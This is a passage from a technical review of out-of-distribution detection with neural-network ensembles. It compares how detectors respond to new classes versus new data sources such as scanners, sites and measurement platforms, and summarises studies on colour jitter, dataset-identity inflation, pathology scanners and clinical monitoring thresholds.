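| ResNet-18, light jitter | 64.1% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-18, heavy jitter | 59.9% | 72.2% |
| Vision transformer, no jitter | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Vision transformer, light jitter | 49.7% | 70.0% |

Without jitter, the ensembles detected red ink slightly better than the other colours. With jitter, they detected the other colours better, and by a much larger margin, mainly because red ink became harder to detect. The ensemble of vision transformers detected red ink no better than chance. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because the test used the same 22 red-ink photographs, but there is no sign that jitter solved the problem for ensembles.

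The second remedy worked better for some feature-based methods. Anthony and colleagues found the five directions in the feature space that best separated similar from dissimilar colours, then removed them before computing the OOD score. They chose the directions using colour charts and tested the result on ink:

| Score | Before: similar / dissimilar | After: similar / dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% / 63.6% | 77.5% / 75.8% |
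| FeatureNorm | 75.1% / 52.9% | 75.3% / 74.5% |
| XOOD-M | 80.8% / 63.9% | 68.5% / 61.0% |

For Mahalanobis distance and FeatureNorm, this nearly closed the gap by improving the detection of dissimilar ink. For XOOD-M, the gap narrowed only because detection of similar ink got much worse. Removing ten directions instead of five reduced the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance to 53.7% for similar ink and 59.4% for dissimilar ink, apparently because it also removed information needed for detection.

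This remedy requires examples of artefacts labelled by colour, which may not be available for an unexpected input. It also changes a network's internal features, so a developer can't apply it directly to an ensemble's averaged probabilities.

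## What do changes of data source show?

Swapping a background or recolouring a mark changes part of an image but not the camera, site or file processing. Most OOD tests change these too, so a detector with a high AUROC may be responding to the new classes or only to the new source.

### Changing content and source separately

A researcher can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test the effect of source, compare familiar cats and dogs with cats and dogs from a new source. To test the effect of content, compare the same familiar images with airplanes from the old source. Idealized detectors would give these AUROCs:

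| What the detector responds to | Known classes, new source | New classes, same source | New classes, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | About 0.5 | High | High |
| New sources only | High | About 0.5 | High |
| Both | High | High | High |

Many benchmarks use only the comparison in the last column, where all three detectors look alike. ImageNet-OOD, which takes its new classes from ImageNet's own collection, belongs in the middle column.

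Real detectors fall between these extremes. A higher AUROC for airplanes than for a new camera doesn't show that content matters more than the camera in general, because a more unusual camera might have given a higher AUROC than the airplanes did.

Content is also hard to hold fixed. A second hospital may have older patients or more advanced disease as well as a different scanner.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, ran both kinds of test on fetal ultrasound. They trained networks on four standard views of the fetus (abdomen, brain, femur and thorax) from a dataset called SONAI. To change the source, they used the same four views from another site with similar scanners, and from African clinics with less advanced ones. To change the content, they used other views from SONAI.

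They also trained separate networks on the SONAI images to identify the view, the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's weight group. With eight uncertainty methods and five seeds for each task, this made 160 models. For almost every method, the networks trained to identify scanners were best at detecting images from new sites. The networks trained to identify views were by far the best at detecting new views from SONAI. Since the training images were the same, the labels must have affected whether uncertainty responded to source or to content.

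When both changed at once, the scanner classifiers did slightly better than the view classifiers. Wong and colleagues suggest this happened because some of those images came from different probes or settings, so this test alone doesn't show that scanner classifiers are better at recognizing unfamiliar anatomy.

The "ensemble" among the eight methods was a single network with several randomly initialized heads. Separately trained networks would probably depend on the task in the same way, because they would still be trained on the same labels.

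### When a detector learns to recognize a dataset

Some developers fit a detector to examples of OOD data, for instance by learning how much weight to give each of several scores. They usually then test it on other images from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this test can catch a detector that has memorized individual images, but not one that has learned to recognize the dataset.

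They split each OOD dataset in half. Under the usual protocol, they fitted a detector to one half of, say, Textures and tested it on the other half. Under the hold-out protocol, they fitted it to all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same half of Textures. They call the difference in AUROC the inflation.

The experiments used 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The baseline score needs no OOD data. In the network's feature space, it compares an image's distance from the nearest class with how much its distances from all the classes vary.

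| Detector | ImageNet: usual test | ImageNet: dataset held out | CIFAR-100: usual test | CIFAR-100: dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No OOD data | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| Linear fit to 13 scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, fitting to all the features seemed to gain 9.78 points, but the gain was only 2.52 points when the dataset was new to the detector. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points became a loss of 6.14. The ImageNet detector's error at a fixed threshold (FPR@95) changed even more, from 5% in the usual test to 35% on held-out datasets.

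The inflation depended much more on whether the detector had information about which known class an image resembled than on how many parameters it had. When Lee and Kang replaced the linear fit to 13 scores with increasingly large networks, from 13 parameters to about 540,000, held-out AUROC fell by only 0.34 points. Ordinary overfitting therefore doesn't explain the inflation well.

Suppose the OOD examples are foxes, which lie fairly near "dog" in the feature space. A detector might learn that images at that distance from "dog" are unfamiliar, but that would not help it detect an owl that lies nearer to "cat". A detector given only the distance to the nearest class, and not which class it is, could learn a rule that also works for the owl.

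To test this, Lee and Kang fitted detectors to each image's distances from all the classes, listed either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each one belongs to. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.33 points with the distances in class order and 3.11 points with them sorted. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83 points, respectively.

For a linear detector, they derived a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image in one OOD dataset, scaled by the spread of the features. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. A detector fitted to the dataset itself separates its mean score from that of familiar images by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. One fitted to the other datasets achieves only ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the loss is

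‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ)

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92. The held-out AUROC falls to 0.90 when cos θ = 0.9 and to 0.71 when cos θ = 0.4. Lee and Kang measured similar average cosines, 0.91 without access to class identity and 0.42 with it. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

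"Dataset identity" is broader than source, however. iNaturalist and Textures differ in content as well as source, since iNaturalist shows plants and Textures shows patterned surfaces. A detector that fails on a new dataset may have learned the old one's content rather than its cameras or compression, and the effect of class order suggests that content is at least part of the reason. The study shows that most of the gain was specific to a dataset, but not how much of it came from the source.

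Lee and Kang tested only single networks. An ordinary ensemble scored by entropy isn't fitted to OOD data, so its results can't be inflated in this way. The problem could arise if a developer used OOD images to learn weights for ensemble entropy, mutual information and energy. It could also arise in the ensembles of Țifrea and colleagues, whose members train on an unlabelled batch that includes the new classes. Tuning one constant on the benchmark's designated validation dataset caused almost no inflation, so such simple tuning seems safe.

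### An ensemble across laboratories and instruments

*Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* (Iversen, Renard and Baum, 2026) gives more direct evidence about ensembles, although its data aren't images. Its ten networks predict how sensitive cancer cells are to a drug, using the activity of 2,089 genes and the drug's chemical structure. The networks differ in their random seeds and training examples.

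The answer is a number, so each member predicts a mean and a variance instead of class probabilities. The variance of the members' means measures their disagreement. The average of their predicted variances measures the predicted noise in the answer, much as average entropy does for a classifier.

In the main test of source, they trained models on the CTRPv2 drug screen, with gene activity measured by RNA sequencing. They then used the models' uncertainty to separate held-out CTRPv2 examples from three other sets:

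| Unfamiliar data | What changed | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| GDSC screen, harmonized to use the same RNA sequencing data source | Mainly the biology and the mix of cells | AUROC about 0.6 |
| BeatAML, also RNA sequencing | The laboratory, and patients' leukaemia cells instead of cultured cell lines | Stronger, and flagged by all models |
| GDSC screen with its own microarray data | The measurement platform, as well as the laboratory and population | Strongest, and flagged by all models except a single network that predicted its own variance |

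Iversen and colleagues give a number in the main text only for the harmonized data and plot the other AUROCs.

The two GDSC tests are the most informative pair because they use drug responses from the same screen and differ mainly in how the laboratories measured gene activity. Detection was weak when the measurement methods matched and strong when they differed, which suggests that most of the separation came from the measurement platform. The BeatAML result is harder to interpret because the laboratory and the type of patient sample changed together.

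An image researcher could copy this design by making two sources as alike as possible and measuring how much of the AUROC remains. The values may differ for images, because changing from sequencing to microarrays can affect nearly all of the gene inputs at once, whereas researchers often train image networks on randomly recoloured and cropped images, which makes the networks less sensitive to some differences between cameras.

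The better score may also differ between regression and classification. Disagreement responded to changes in the gene data more reliably than predicted noise did, while average entropy usually beat mutual information in image ensembles with many classes. Members of a classifier ensemble can't disagree much when they are unsure, whereas the means of regression members can lie any distance apart, however large their predicted variances are.

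Prediction errors also rose with uncertainty across the three datasets. An alarm about the new platform would therefore have correctly indicated a loss of accuracy, even if it provided little information about new biology.

### What the endoscopy study measured

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested ensemble entropy on images of the digestive tract with a change of resolution. They used a fold ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, each trained on different cross-validation folds, to classify images as normal or abnormal.

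For the resolution test, the training and validation pool contained 837 images of 1349 × 1071 pixels, and the test set contained 5,909 images of other sizes. The networks received every image at 224 × 224 pixels, so they could respond only to traces of the original resolution, such as sharpness, or to other differences associated with it.

The AUROC for telling abnormal images from normal ones fell from 0.994 with a random split to 0.723 with the resolution split. This AUROC doesn't measure how well entropy separates unfamiliar resolutions from familiar ones.

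The entropy results concern abstention, or selective prediction. Under the resolution split, accuracy was 68.3% on all images and 85.2% on the quarter with the lowest entropy, so entropy helped to find errors after the change. But the ensemble missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter. Its advantage over one network's softmax confidence was also small. The area under the curve of accuracy against the share of images answered was 0.786 for the ensemble and 0.779 for the single network.

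Combining the reported accuracies with the mean entropies of correct and incorrect predictions gives an overall mean entropy of about 0.11 bits for the random split and 0.33 bits for the resolution split. Each split had its own ensemble, trained on a pool of about 5,400 images for the random split and 837 for the resolution split. The smaller pool could raise entropy on all images, so the difference is not clear evidence that the ensemble detects new resolutions. An OOD test would use one ensemble to score held-out images of both the old and new resolutions.

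Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues acknowledge that the small training pool may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. They add that resolution may be linked to the device, the anatomy and the type of disease.

### The same tissue on different scanners

Pathology allows a much better-controlled test, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide with several scanners. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, with each region captured by five scanners. An ensemble could score all five versions of a region, and almost any difference between the scores would come from the scanner or imperfect alignment. A new-class detector should give all five versions about the same score.

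Few published ensemble tests are this well controlled. A test in *FiLM-Ensemble* (2022) comes close to isolating the data source, but the patients change too. A deep ensemble trained on one collection of retinal images for glaucoma had an AUROC of 77% to 78% at detecting images from another collection, REFUGE. The paper treats a higher AUROC as better. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, where they count corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD. A detector of new classes would ideally have an AUROC close to 50% in both tests.

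Altering the original images keeps the patients the same. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) tested an ensemble of five networks trained on BoneAge images, first changing the contrast to imitate a moderate shift and then using images from BreastPathQ, an unrelated dataset. The ensemble responded more strongly to the unrelated images than a single calibrated network with dropout, but the two methods gave comparable results when only the contrast changed. An artificial change of contrast is much simpler than a change of scanner.

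*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a five-member ensemble trained to recognize tumours on slides from three medical centres that used 3DHistech scanners, and tested on slides from two other centres that used Philips and Hamamatsu scanners. The task stays the same, but the centre changes along with the scanner, and the experiment measures selective classification rather than OOD detection. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* shows examples in which an ensemble was highly uncertain about tissue with unseen stain colours or low contrast. These examples suggest that the ensemble is sensitive to appearance, but they don't show how often this happens.

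Studies of single models give reason to expect a scanner effect. *UWarp* (2025) compared one breast cancer model's predictions for the same points of tissue on five scanners and found that agreement varied between scanner pairs. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that slides grouped by scanner instead of by specimen in feature plots for all but one of the large pretrained models it examined. Ensemble members built on the same pretrained features could share this sensitivity to the scanner.

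The same design would work for cameras. Image generators are harder to test, because two generators given the same description usually produce different scenes. A researcher would have to check that the objects, poses and backgrounds matched before attributing a change in score to the generator.

### When should a new source raise an alarm?

An alarm about a new data source is useful when the classifier is less accurate on data from that source. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023), the accuracy of a tumour classifier ranged from 75.9% to 92.6% across hospitals. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* reports a larger drop on a new scanner, where the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for moderately abnormal cells fell from 0.71 to 0.39.

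*Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* reports classifiers that had a perfect AUROC for diagnosis on validation slides from their own centre, but only 0.63 to 0.69 on slides from other centres. A threshold on uncertainty that removed at most 10% of the internal predictions removed more than half of the external ones. The threshold would have given a valuable warning, although many unreliable predictions would still have passed. The uncertainty came from dropout in a single network, not from a deep ensemble.

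A new scanner doesn't always cause such a loss. *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023) trained segmentation networks on one scanner at a time and tested them on the others. The overlap with the correct outlines fell by at most 0.08 for networks trained on one of the scanners, but by up to 0.38 for networks trained on another. An alarm about the same change of scanner can therefore be justified for one network and false for another.

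Suppose a detector flags 600 of 1,000 images from a new scanner, and its flags are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier is still 95% accurate, 570 of the flagged answers are correct. If accuracy has fallen to 65%, 390 are correct and 210 are wrong. In that case, the flags are a good reason to check the scanner, but they don't help a doctor choose which images to review, because the unflagged images have the same error rate.

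Wong and colleagues found that uncertainty from the scanner classifiers was best at detecting new sites, but uncertainty from the view classifiers was generally better for deciding when the view classifier should abstain. They recommend choosing a method by its OOD detection performance for monitoring incoming data, and by its abstention results for referring difficult cases to a clinician.

Monitoring can use groups of images instead of deciding about each image separately. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* applies statistical tests to groups to detect a change in the hospitals the images come from. If a new scanner raises the average score by 0.2 standard deviations and scores are normally distributed, AUROC for single images is only 0.56. But the average score of 400 independent images would be four standard errors above the old average,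 which is a clear signal.

A change of source can also change how many images a threshold accepts. *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology* (2022) notes that uncertainty estimates can shift on external data. A threshold that accepts 95% of images at the old hospital may therefore accept far fewer at the new one. Before deployment, an operator can label a separate sample from the new site and, if accuracy has held up, use it to reset the threshold. Resetting the threshold when accuracy has fallen would hide a useful warning that the model performs worse at the new site.
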